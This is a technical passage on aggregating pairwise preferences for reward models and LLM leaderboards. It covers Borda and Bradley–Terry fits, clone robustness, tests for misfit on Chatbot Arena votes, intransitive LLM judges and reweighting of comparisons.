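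The same reasoning applies to any method that gives every candidate a single score, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Majority-vote labels turn the Borda count into the Copeland rule. This keeps A ahead of B in population P whether or not C is present, but in population Q all three candidates tie, and removing C puts A ahead of B. Majority rule itself satisfies Arrow's condition, as Maskin notes, but it fails unrestricted domain because it produces a cycle rather than a ranking in population Q.

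Arrow's theorem guarantees only that independence of irrelevant alternatives fails for some combination of rankings. It doesn't show how common such combinations are. If scores fit the win probabilities exactly both before and after people change their rankings, the order of A and B depends only on their direct comparison, so independence holds.

### Whether C's position is evidence

Arrow's condition has a practical purpose, which is to prevent a minor candidate from deciding a contest between two others. Maskin gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States:

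- 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio.
- 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump.
- 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio.

Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved him to the bottom of their ranking, Kasich would win. Rubio is a spoiler because he takes first places from Kasich.

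Maskin argues that a weaker condition, modified IIA, is enough to prevent this. It requires the collective order of x and y to be the same in two sets of rankings if each individual ranks x and y in the same order in both sets, with the same number of candidates between them. Nobody in the example ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, before or after the change, so the condition rules out the reversal.

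The Borda count satisfies modified IIA because each voter who prefers x to y adds one point to x's lead, plus one for every candidate they rank between the two. In the primary example, Kasich leads Trump by 0.20 points per voter whether the 25% put Rubio first or last.

C plays a different role in population P. The 35% who switch from B, C, A to B, A, C no longer rank C between B and A, so modified IIA allows the collective order of A and B to change. C is not a spoiler in Maskin's sense either. If everyone ranked C last and 10% then moved it to the top, A's lead over B would stay at 0.20 points per annotator. B takes the lead only when the 35% move C between B and A.

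In Maskin's defence of the Borda count, that middle position is a sign of a stronger preference. Suppose an observer cannot tell the candidates apart, so that every assignment of a person's high, middle and low values to A, B and C is equally likely. If C lies between B and A, the gap between B and A is high minus low. Otherwise the gap is either high minus middle or middle minus low, with equal probability, and the average is half of high minus low. The expected gap is therefore twice as large when C is in between, which matches the Borda count's two points instead of one.

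On this reading, the 60% who prefer A to B in population P contribute 0.60 to A, since none of them ranks C between the two. The 5% who rank the candidates B, A, C contribute 0.05 to B, and the 35% who rank them B, C, A contribute 0.70. B therefore leads by 0.15. After the switch, B's supporters contribute only 0.40, and A leads by 0.20. A defender of the Borda count would say that the result changed because the evidence about strength of feeling changed.

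The axioms that single out the Borda count in Maskin's proof are modified IIA, continuity, unrestricted domain and four others:

- Anonymity: all voters count equally.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike.
- Positive responsiveness: a candidate that rises in individual rankings does not fall in the collective one, and a rise against a tied rival breaks the tie.
- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups produce the same strict ranking, its top candidate also wins when the groups combine.

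The proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters by adding an axiom that the rule must not react too strongly to small changes in preferences.

Modified IIA singles out the Borda count only in combination with the other axioms. Maskin credits Gabriel Gendler with a three-candidate rule that satisfies all of them except ranking consistency, and Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies such alternatives further. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken Arrow's condition in a different way, called Coherent IIA, and prove that with five other axioms it singles out a method known as Split Cycle. This method discards the narrowest majority win in each cycle and accepts all the others. Population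 P has no majority cycle, so A defeats B under Split Cycle.

The case for Borda is weakest when a language model generates the candidates. Maskin defends the ignorant observer by pointing out that people choose a voting rule before they know which candidates it will have to rank. But a developer knows in advance that many generated responses will resemble each other. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, most people who prefer B to A will rank C between them, however weak their preference is. C's position is then evidence that it resembles B, and the developer can infer little from it about how strongly people prefer B to A.

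Halpern and colleagues explain that such resemblance is common because a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer. One substantive answer can therefore appear in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions in the data is often arbitrary, since it depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses as much as on what people prefer. Maskin's defence is more convincing for a fixed list of distinct options, such as five proposed policies, than for a sample of generated text.

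### Near-copies of a candidate

The objection is clearest for exact copies, which add no information about people's preferences. Voting theorists call a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not affect which of the other candidates wins or whether one of the clones wins.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models, where two responses are rarely identical but may be very close. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance, adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the new response nearly the same score as the existing one and changes every other score by no more than that tolerance. They prove that the usual maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty on large scores does not have this property.

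Their counterexample has three groups of annotators, each following Bradley–Terry. Every group gives its favourite a score of log 100, its second choice log 10 and its last choice 0.

| Share of annotators | Order |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 30% | c, a, b |
| 30% | b, c, a |

On average, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. With these three candidates and equal weights, a's score is 0.12 higher than b's. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead of a by 0.10, because the copy is another opponent that b beats 64% of the time but a beats only 45% of the time. In a Borda count, the copy also adds another candidate between b and a for the group that ranks b first, c second and a third, as if that group now preferred b more strongly.

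Copying a candidate can lower its rank. In population P, with equal frequencies, two extra copies of B reduce C's share of the draws to 1/5, which is below 2/9, so A moves ahead of B. The copies give A more opponents that it beats. Adding copies of C would help B instead, because B beats C by a wide margin. If scores fit the win probabilities exactly, copies don't change the order, because the old scores still fit and each copy takes the score of its original.

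A developer can merge exact copies before fitting, but near-copies are harder because someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones.

They also tested for the problem in generated text. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. They built one preference dataset from these descriptions and another with near-copies added, then trained a neural network on each to score a description from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. With the near-copies added, the topic with the highest average score changed from romance to art.

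Both datasets were fairly large, so Procaccia and colleagues rule out chance variation as the only cause. But the study covers a single prompt, and a language model replaced the human annotators. They caution that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such sharply separate topics, and draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. The study shows that near-copies can change what a trained network rewards most, even when each response appears in only one comparison.

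### Choosing from more than two responses

The failures that Xu and colleagues found come from Luce's condition itself. Suppose that half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a menu offers "dog", "cat" and "feline", where "feline" is just another word for a cat. If the three words have equal scores, the model predicts that only a third of people will choose "dog", instead of half.

The same error can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators like one kind of response and 40% like another, and each menu contains two responses of the first kind and one of the second. The majority splits its choices evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A fit based on Luce's formula gives the minority's response the highest score, by log(4/3), or 0.29. If annotators see only one response of each kind, the majority's response leads by 0.41.

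Pairwise comparisons avoid this failure because the population's pairwise choices fit Bradley–Terry exactly. A response of the first kind beats one of the second 60% of the time, and two responses of the same kind tie. A population can therefore pass the cycle test on every pair and still violate Luce's condition on larger menus.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the reversal with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Both models answered the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and GPT-3.5 usually gave the shorter answer. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, looking for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers it had to choose from.

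The team trained reward models on 800 menus of each type. When the menus had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. When they had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it tended to favour GPT-3.5, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

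A related problem can arise even with pairwise votes if a method uses a language model's own probabilities as the scores. Xu and colleagues consider a case where 60% of people prefer any of 10 messages to any of 100 others. A model that matches these votes makes each of the 10 messages 1.5 times as probable as each of the 100, so the 10 together have a probability of only 15/115, or 13%. They expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways.

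Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust, but warn that this could have its own flaws. The result depends on which pairs the developer keeps. If the developer pairs only the chosen answer with each rejected one, the GPT-3.5 answer wins 0.30/(0.30 + 0.233), or 56%, of its recorded comparisons with each GPT-4 answer, so the reversal remains. UltraFeedback's rule of pairing the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one selects comparisons similarly and would produce the same bias if raters disagreed and some responses were near-copies. If annotators instead rank the whole menu and the developer keeps every pair, the GPT-3.5 answer wins only 30% of its comparisons, and the fitted scores rank GPT-4's answers first.

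## Testing real comparison data for misfit

The examples so far assume that the true win probabilities are known, but a real dataset contains only vote counts. Because counts are noisy, the cycle sums in real data are almost never exactly zero, even when Bradley–Terry scores describe the annotators perfectly. An analyst therefore has to check whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce, and then whether it affects the ranking. The following steps do both:

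1. Count the comparisons and the wins for every pair, and decide how to treat ties.
2. Check that the compared pairs link all the candidates, and count the loops.
3. Fit the scores.
4. Compare the observed log-odds with the fitted score gap for each pair.
5. Test whether the total misfit exceeds chance, using a likelihood-ratio test and a parametric bootstrap.
6. Refit with other plausible pair weights and with some candidates left out.
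7. Report which orderings survive every refit.

### Loops make misfit visible

If the compared pairs link all the candidates, the number of independent loops is the number of pairs minus the number of candidates, plus one. For example, three candidates with all three pairs compared have one loop. Without loops, scores match every observed win rate exactly, as shown earlier, so extra votes on the same pairs cannot reveal misfit.

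Some evaluations can never reveal misfit because the pairs they compare form no loops. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers of other models, compares every model with one fixed baseline. The pairs form a star with the baseline at the centre, so no result could contradict the scores.

A graph with many loops can still contain pairs that lie on no loop. A pair lies on no loop if removing it would split the candidates into two unconnected groups. The fit reproduces such a pair's win rate exactly, so the pair contributes nothing to the test. The analyst should also check at this stage that finite scores exist, using the chains of wins that Butler and Whelan describe.

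### Misfit or noise

The likelihood-ratio test compares the Bradley–Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own win probability. The test statistic is

G = 2 Σ n D(p̂‖q),

where n is the number of votes on a pair, p̂ is the observed win rate, q is the fitted one and D is the divergence defined earlier. If Bradley–Terry is correct and every pair has many votes, G follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of independent loops. Its average value is then also the number of loops.

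Suppose that annotators from population P vote 100 times on each pair and the counts happen to match the true probabilities.

| Pair | Observed wins | Expected wins | Observed log-odds | Fitted gap | Contribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 44.6 | 0.41 | −0.22 | 9.5 |
| B over C | 90 | 74.6 | 2.20 | 1.08 | 15.1 |
| A over C | 55 | 70.4 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 10.5 |

G is about 35. With one loop, G would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time if Bradley–Terry held, so the test firmly rejects Bradley–Terry. The test cannot identify which pair causes the misfit, because all three errors come from the same nonzero cycle sum. With many overlapping loops, large errors clustered around one candidate or one kind of pair are more informative.

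The chi-squared approximation can be poor when some pairs have few votes. A parametric bootstrap avoids the approximation by simulating the noise. The analyst simulates new votes from the fitted probabilities, keeping each pair's actual number of comparisons, then refits the scores and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated datasets with at least as much misfit as the real one. The same method works for other measures of misfit, such as the cyclic share of the log-odds. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops another test and proves that its detection threshold is optimal when every pair has been compared.

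A dataset that passes the test may be too small to reveal a misfit. For population P, about 11 votes per pair give an even chance of rejecting Bradley–Terry at the 5% level. The two-group mixture has a much smaller misfit and needs about 350 votes per pair for the same chance.

### The cycle test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied these tests to 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles between 64 language models. Xing excluded ties (31% of the battles), kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and then took the largest group of models linked by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes, with 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops. Xing added half a win to each side of every pair to keep the estimated log-odds finite.

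The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, it averaged 2.5% and its 95th percentile was 3.5%, giving a bootstrap p-value of 0.008. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 70.6, against an expected value of about 43, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.007.

The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth rule predicts. The 0.0034 is the likelihood-ratio statistic, 70.6, divided by twice the 15,001 votes and then by ln 2 to convert to bits. Much of this loss is noise. Subtracting the 43 expected by chance from the statistic leaves 27.6, or 0.0013 bits per comparison, which is Xing's estimate of the real misfit. That estimate is rough, because with a true excess of this size the statistic would have a standard deviation of about 14, half the excess.

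The result depends on some of Xing's choices. It stays significant with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But the p-value rises to 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side, and the result weakens further if sparsely compared pairs are also included. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena's own scores have counted ties as half a win for each side. The evidence of misfit is therefore weaker for the data behind the leaderboard than for the decisive votes alone.

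Xing also warns that the votes pool many prompts and annotators, and that pooling alone can create cycles. This is plausible, since the misfit of the two-group mixture is about twice Xing's estimate for Arena. When Xing split the votes by topic, the cyclic share exceeded chance most for coding (8.1%, against an average of 4.5% under noise), less for creative prompts and not at all for mathematics. This ordering partly supports Xing's theory that annotators struggle to see important differences, but even the coding result was not significant (p = 0.088).

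*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of pooling prompts by defining the scores differently. It projects the log-odds for each prompt onto scores, then averages those scores over prompts. This requires a model that predicts each prompt's win probabilities, because a typical prompt has only one vote.

Finally, the test covers only the pairs that the platform chose to compare often. It leaves out 422 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models.

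### Larger samples and related models

Tang and colleagues tested whether Bradley–Terry fits 1,493,621 Arena battles between 129 models. They split the battles at random into two halves, constructed extra predictors from the first half, and checked whether these improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the second. If Bradley–Terry were correct, the extra predictors should not help beyond chance. When the predictors were the scores fitted on the first half, the test did not reject Bradley–Terry for Arena. When they used predictors that could represent cyclic match-ups, it did (p = 0.001). Tang and colleagues also rejected Bradley–Terry for chess, Go, tennis and four other games.

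With over a million votes, a test can detect very small departures from Bradley–Terry, so the pattern of the errors matters more than the p-value. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Their explanation is that near-copies are easy to compare because they differ in only a few details.

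This is the uneven difficulty described earlier, and it affects a comparison developers care about, a model's new version against its old one. On held-out votes, plain scores left the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the error but hardly changed the leaderboard's order. The misfit on Arena therefore seems to affect predicted margins much more than ranks, at least for most models.

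### Small misfits and close ranks

A small misfit can still decide the order of models with similar scores. By the one-eighth rule, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical cyclic part of about 0.09 in a pair's log-odds. That is about 2 percentage points in an even contest, or 15 points on the Elo-style scale that leaderboards use, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. On an evenly compared triangle with a cyclic part of that size, the fit would reverse any majority below about 52% that ran in the direction of the loop. Models 100 points apart would normally keep their order.

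Good predictions do not settle which of two closely scored models should rank higher. Tang and colleagues compared five rating systems on the Arena battles, including one that uses each pair's own win rate and another that can represent cycles. Average losses per vote ranged only from 0.6602 to 0.6619, and these two more flexible systems did no better than the single-score systems. But swapping the scores of two models 10 points apart raises the expected loss on votes against a third model by at most 0.0004, less than the difference between Elo (0.6607) and Glicko (0.6602), two standard single-score systems. The swap would barely change an accuracy figure averaged over all votes.

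Predictive accuracy is better evidence for the broad order. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that methods that predicted more accurately also tended to identify the stronger player in more pairs.

### Standard errors when the model is wrong

The sandwich formula, which corrects the standard errors when no scores fit, uses four quantities. For each vote, let

- x be a column of numbers with 1 for the first candidate, −1 for the second and 0 for all others;
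- y be 1 if the first candidate won and 0 otherwise;
- q be the fitted probability that the first candidate wins;
- v be the weight of the vote, which is 1 in an ordinary fit.

With one candidate's score fixed at zero and its entry left out of x, the formula is

V = H⁻¹ J H⁻¹, where H = Σ v q(1 − q) x xᵀ and J = Σ v² (y − q)² x xᵀ.

The sums run over all votes, and x xᵀ is the table of products of the entries of x. H measures how sharply the loss curves around the fitted scores, and J measures how much the loss gradient varies from vote to vote. V has the variances of the scores on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, so the variance of A's lead over B is V(A,A) + V(B,B) − 2V(A,B). If the model is correct and every weight is 1, (y − q)² averages q(1 − q), so J is about equal to H and V reduces to the usual H⁻¹.

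For population P with 1,000 votes per pair, the usual formula and the sandwich formula give almost the same standard error for the gap between A and B (0.0537 and 0.0545), so similar standard errors do not mean that the model fits. The 95% interval for B's lead is 0.11 to 0.32, but when A–B has three times the weight, A leads by a margin far outside that interval. The interval covers the limiting scores for one query distribution, and its width does not reflect how they would change under another.

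Chiang and colleagues explicitly define Arena's scores as the best Bradley–Terry fit when all pairs are equally likely to be compared, and they weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability. They chose sandwich intervals over bootstrap intervals because the sandwich intervals were narrower in large samples.

*A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) notes that in small samples, sandwich intervals often cover the limiting values less frequently than their stated confidence level. The sandwich formula also treats votes as independent, which is wrong if one person casts many of them. A clustered version sums the terms (y − q)x within each group of related votes, then squares each sum.

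The choice of groups can greatly change the standard error. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, groups results by pair. The misfit on a pair then counts as variation between pairs and does not average out as votes accumulate. For population P, grouping by pair would raise the standard error from 0.05 to 0.54, so the interval would include both orders of A and B. Three pairs are far too few for the clustered formula to be reliable, but with many pairs it shows how much the scores might change if a different sample of pairs were compared.

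For reward models, Frauen and colleagues warn that standard methods generally don't produce valid intervals when a flexible neural network supplies the scores.

### Intransitive judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and testing a judge on every pair costs little. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers of 20 models to AlpacaEval's instructions. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts. For four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive.

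| Strength gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both wide | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Wide, then narrow | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Narrow, then wide | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Both narrow | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that compared three answers in pairs by flipping a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its preferences changed when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer intransitive cases than showing the answers in a random order. Some cycles remained even when the order of the answers did not change any verdict.

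Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no majority cycle, but Bradley–Terry scores still didn't fit them exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

That difference is enough to change a ranking based on a single baseline. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o, 72% to 68%. With Llama 3 70B as the baseline, GPT-4o ranks first, 68% to 67%. Across all 20 possible baselines, only 20% of the models kept the same rank, and two rankings agreed on average on 61% of positions. Changing the baseline is an extreme form of reweighting because it moves all the weight to a different set of pairs. Some of the instability is probably noise, because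 a one-point gap on about 800 instructions is within sampling error.

Rates of intransitive preferences vary widely among other judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges. Today's stronger models may therefore do better, although Gemini 2.5 is newer than GPT-4o and had about three times its rate. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) calculates the rate separately for each document, which can reveal a few very inconsistent cases that an average would hide.

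These rates measure inconsistency and do not replace the cycle test. A judge whose verdicts vary at random produces cycles even when its win probabilities fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, but those cycles are equally common in both directions. A clear excess in one direction is therefore the sign of misfit.

### Intransitivity in games

Intransitivity can differ a lot between games. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model that allows cycles to professional matches in StarCraft II, a strategy game, and in tennis. For StarCraft II, it predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, against 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. For tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly better, with 65.8% against 65.2%.

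In the fitted StarCraft II model, 70% of all sets of three players violate strong stochastic transitivity. This figure is an estimate rather than a direct measurement, because fewer than 2% of the pairs in the training data had ever met. For comparison, 75% of the sets would violate the condition if every win probability were drawn independently at random. The better predictions are stronger evidence, but they also depend on the method. On a larger collection of StarCraft matches from the same website, Tang and colleagues found that Elo predicted the next result better than a system that can represent cycles. They attribute such results to sparse data, because a flexible model needs many games per player before it predicts better.

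### Which orderings survive

Even if the Bradley–Terry model fits, a close ranking may depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores exactly. Because of the exact refit, every reversal it reports is real, but it may miss smaller sets that would also change the top model.

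| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have unusual influence because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to y − q, the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, one loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as one win pulls it up.

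This worst-case search shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that losing two random votes would change the leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six models, and Huang and colleagues find that rankings are generally more robust when the gaps between scores are wider.

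Removing individual votes tests whether a lead is larger than the noise. To test whether the lead depends on how often each pair was compared, the analyst needs to change the weight of whole pairs. It is useful to refit the scores with the actual counts, with equal weights for all pairs, and with the weight of each heavily compared pair halved or doubled. The analyst should also refit without each candidate in turn, and without each group of near-copies.

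The earlier refits for population P reversed the order of A and B. They put C above B only when annotators hardly ever compared B with C, and they never put C above A. The report for P should therefore place A and B above C, leave the order of A and B open, and state separately that 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

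## Choosing the weights, or giving up the single score

In population P, the order of A and B depends on how often annotators compare each pair. An analyst can either choose the pair weights deliberately or report something other than one score per candidate.

### Reweighting votes to a chosen target

Suppose annotators from population P compare A with B 600 times, and each of the other two pairs 200 times. A–B has three times the weight of each other pair, which is above the threshold of 1.75, so the fit puts A ahead of B by 0.15. An analyst who wants the ranking that equal frequencies would have given doesn't need new votes. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies the loss on each vote by

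v = (target probability of the pair) / (sampling probability of the pair).

With equal targets of 1/3, each A–B vote gets a weight of (1/3)/0.6 = 0.56, and every other vote gets (1/3)/0.2 = 1.67. The 600 votes on A–B now count as 333, as do the 200 votes on each of the other two pairs. The refitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.22. The method works because multiplying a pair's sampling probability by its weight v cancels the sampling probability and leaves the target. An analyst who doesn't know the sampling probabilities can use each pair's actual share of the votes instead.

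The second ranking is no more correct than the first. The same 60% of annotators prefer A to B in both, and there is no "true" order of A and B for reweighting to recover. Reweighting still ranks the candidates by how well they do over a set of comparisons, but uses a different set from the one that happened to be made.

### Which frequencies to aim for

Under most natural targets, each candidate has a probability, and both members of a pair are drawn from that distribution. The fit then ranks candidates by their Borda scores against that distribution. In population P, the result depends only on C's probability.

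| Target | A, B and C's shares | A's Borda score minus B's | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.050 | B |
| Candidates as users meet them | 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.055 | A |
| Outputs of a model early in training | 20%, 20%, 60% | −0.170 | B |
| Outputs of the same model later | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.055 | A |

The shares in the last three rows are invented, but each describes a plausible situation.

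The default target in the Chatbot Arena paper by Chiang and colleagues gives every pair of models equal weight. The main argument for this target is that the operator's choice of battles no longer affects the limiting scores. The scores still depend on which models are listed, because an obsolete model that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one, and a company with ten similar models supplies ten of the opponents that every other model is scored against.

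Weighting models by how often users encounter them suits someone choosing a product. A model's Borda score is then its chance of beating the answer a typical user would otherwise have received. But a change in market share can reorder the ranking even when the models and opinions stay the same.

For a reward model, the relevant candidates are the answers that the language model in training is likely to produce, because the reward model will have to score them. A developer can reweight old comparisons towards these answers by multiplying each vote by two ratios, one for each response, of the new model's probability to the old model's. These ratios vary enormously for long texts, so collecting new comparisons is usually more practical. The likely answers also change during training. In the table, scores fitted to the early data rank B first. If training then makes the model produce B most of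 the time, C becomes rare, and scores fitted to new data from the same annotators rank A first.

### Weights that correct for near-copies

None of these targets prevents near-copies from changing the ranking. Procaccia and colleagues propose weights that do. They represent each response as a point in a space S, for example by its embedding, and give a response y the weight

w(y) = the fraction of S that lies closer to y than to any other candidate,

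with ties split equally. The weights add up to 1. The fit then minimises

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x,y) log σ(s(x) − s(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) s(x)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of candidates and the second term is a penalty on large scores. The pair weights have the product form w(x)w(y), so the fitted order is a Borda count against w.

In one example, three candidates are at corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third candidate at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps only 0.025, so together they have 0.42, not far above the 0.375 that the original had alone.

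If a candidate is copied exactly, the original and its copies split its weight evenly and nothing else changes. Adding two copies of B to population P would put A first if all candidates counted equally. If instead A, B and C started with weights of 1/3, B and its two copies would get 1/9 each, A and C would keep their 1/3, and B would stay first.

The guarantee also covers near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how steeply each annotator's values can change across the space. Under this assumption, they prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones in the sense defined earlier, so adding a close enough copy barely changes the other scores.

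However, the ranking can depend on which distance is used to decide what counts as close. Suppose population P's candidates lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. C is the nearest candidate to a quarter of the line, so its weight is 0.25. A and B tie when C's weight is 2/9, and above that B ranks first, as it does here. If a different embedding puts B at 0.6, C's weight falls to 0.20 and A ranks first. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, the developer has to decide which responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

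The choice of reference space S also matters. Procaccia and colleagues interpret their objective as an approximation to the fit from comparing every possible response in S. In their experiment with descriptions of Paris, S was the unit cube in the embedding space. Adding near-copies barely changed the weighted fit's average scores for food, art and romance, but it changed which topic scored highest in the ordinary fit. Other choices of S gave similar results. However, a random point in such a cube need not correspond to any sensible text, and an odd response can get a large weight merely because it is far from all the others.

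The theory also needs many comparisons of every pair, but a generated response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar responses and treating each group as a candidate, which again requires deciding what counts as similar.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot make up for missing votes on a pair that nobody compared, because computing v would require dividing by zero. For example, if annotators from population P never compare A with C, every choice of weights gives the same wrong prediction for that pair. The analyst has to collect the missing votes or choose a target that leaves the pair out.

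Rare pairs cause a milder problem. Suppose A–B makes up 1% of 3,000 votes and the other two pairs share the rest equally. Weighting the three pairs equally gives each of the 30 A–B votes a weight of 33 and every other vote a weight of 0.67. The sandwich standard error of the gap between A and B rises to 0.27, compared with 0.05 for 3,000 evenly spread votes. That is larger than B's lead of 0.22, so we can no longer tell from the data which of the two ranks first. Matching the precision of even sampling would take about 25 times as many votes.

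Analysts often cap large weights to limit this noise, but a cap changes the target. With a cap of 10, A–B would have only 0.3 times the weight of every other pair, and the limiting scores would favour B more than they do when all pairs have equal weight.

Adaptive sampling, which uses earlier votes to decide what to compare next, adds a further complication. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. In their simulation, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the table of win rates to a given precision, and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. The saving was much smaller for the scores, where random sampling needed 17,200 votes and the adaptive rule needed 16,400. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested a tournament that favours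 pairs with uncertain outcomes. With 100 simulated items, the tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to recover the true values better than the tournament did.

In both simulations, every item had a single true value, so they could not show how adaptive sampling affects preferences that no scores fit. For such preferences, adaptive sampling acts as another set of pair weights. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos measure how informative a pair is by p(1 − p), which is largest when either item is equally likely to win. If a developer sampled population P's pairs in proportion to p(1 − p), the pair B and C would get few votes because B wins it easily, and the unweighted fit would put A narrowly ahead of B.

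Inverse weighting can undo the effect of how pairs were sampled if the operator records each pair's probability at every draw. Chiang and colleagues show that dividing by that probability keeps the estimated win rates unbiased even as the sampling rule changes. Chen and colleagues note that Arena changes its sampling weights as models join and leave, so a single average probability per pair would not be enough.

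### The dispute over Arena's sampling

Arena's Bradley–Terry fit reweights votes to compensate for uneven sampling, as it did in the 2024 paper, although the platform now typically gives public models about the same chance of being selected.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined about 2 million battles and 243 public models, and argued that Arena's practice had departed from its stated rules. In a sample of battles from January to March 2025, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while one from Reka, a small startup, peaked at 3.3%. The operators listed 47 models as retired, but the study counted 205 whose sampling had fallen to nearly zero. It also found that some companies could test many unreleased versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers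 work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

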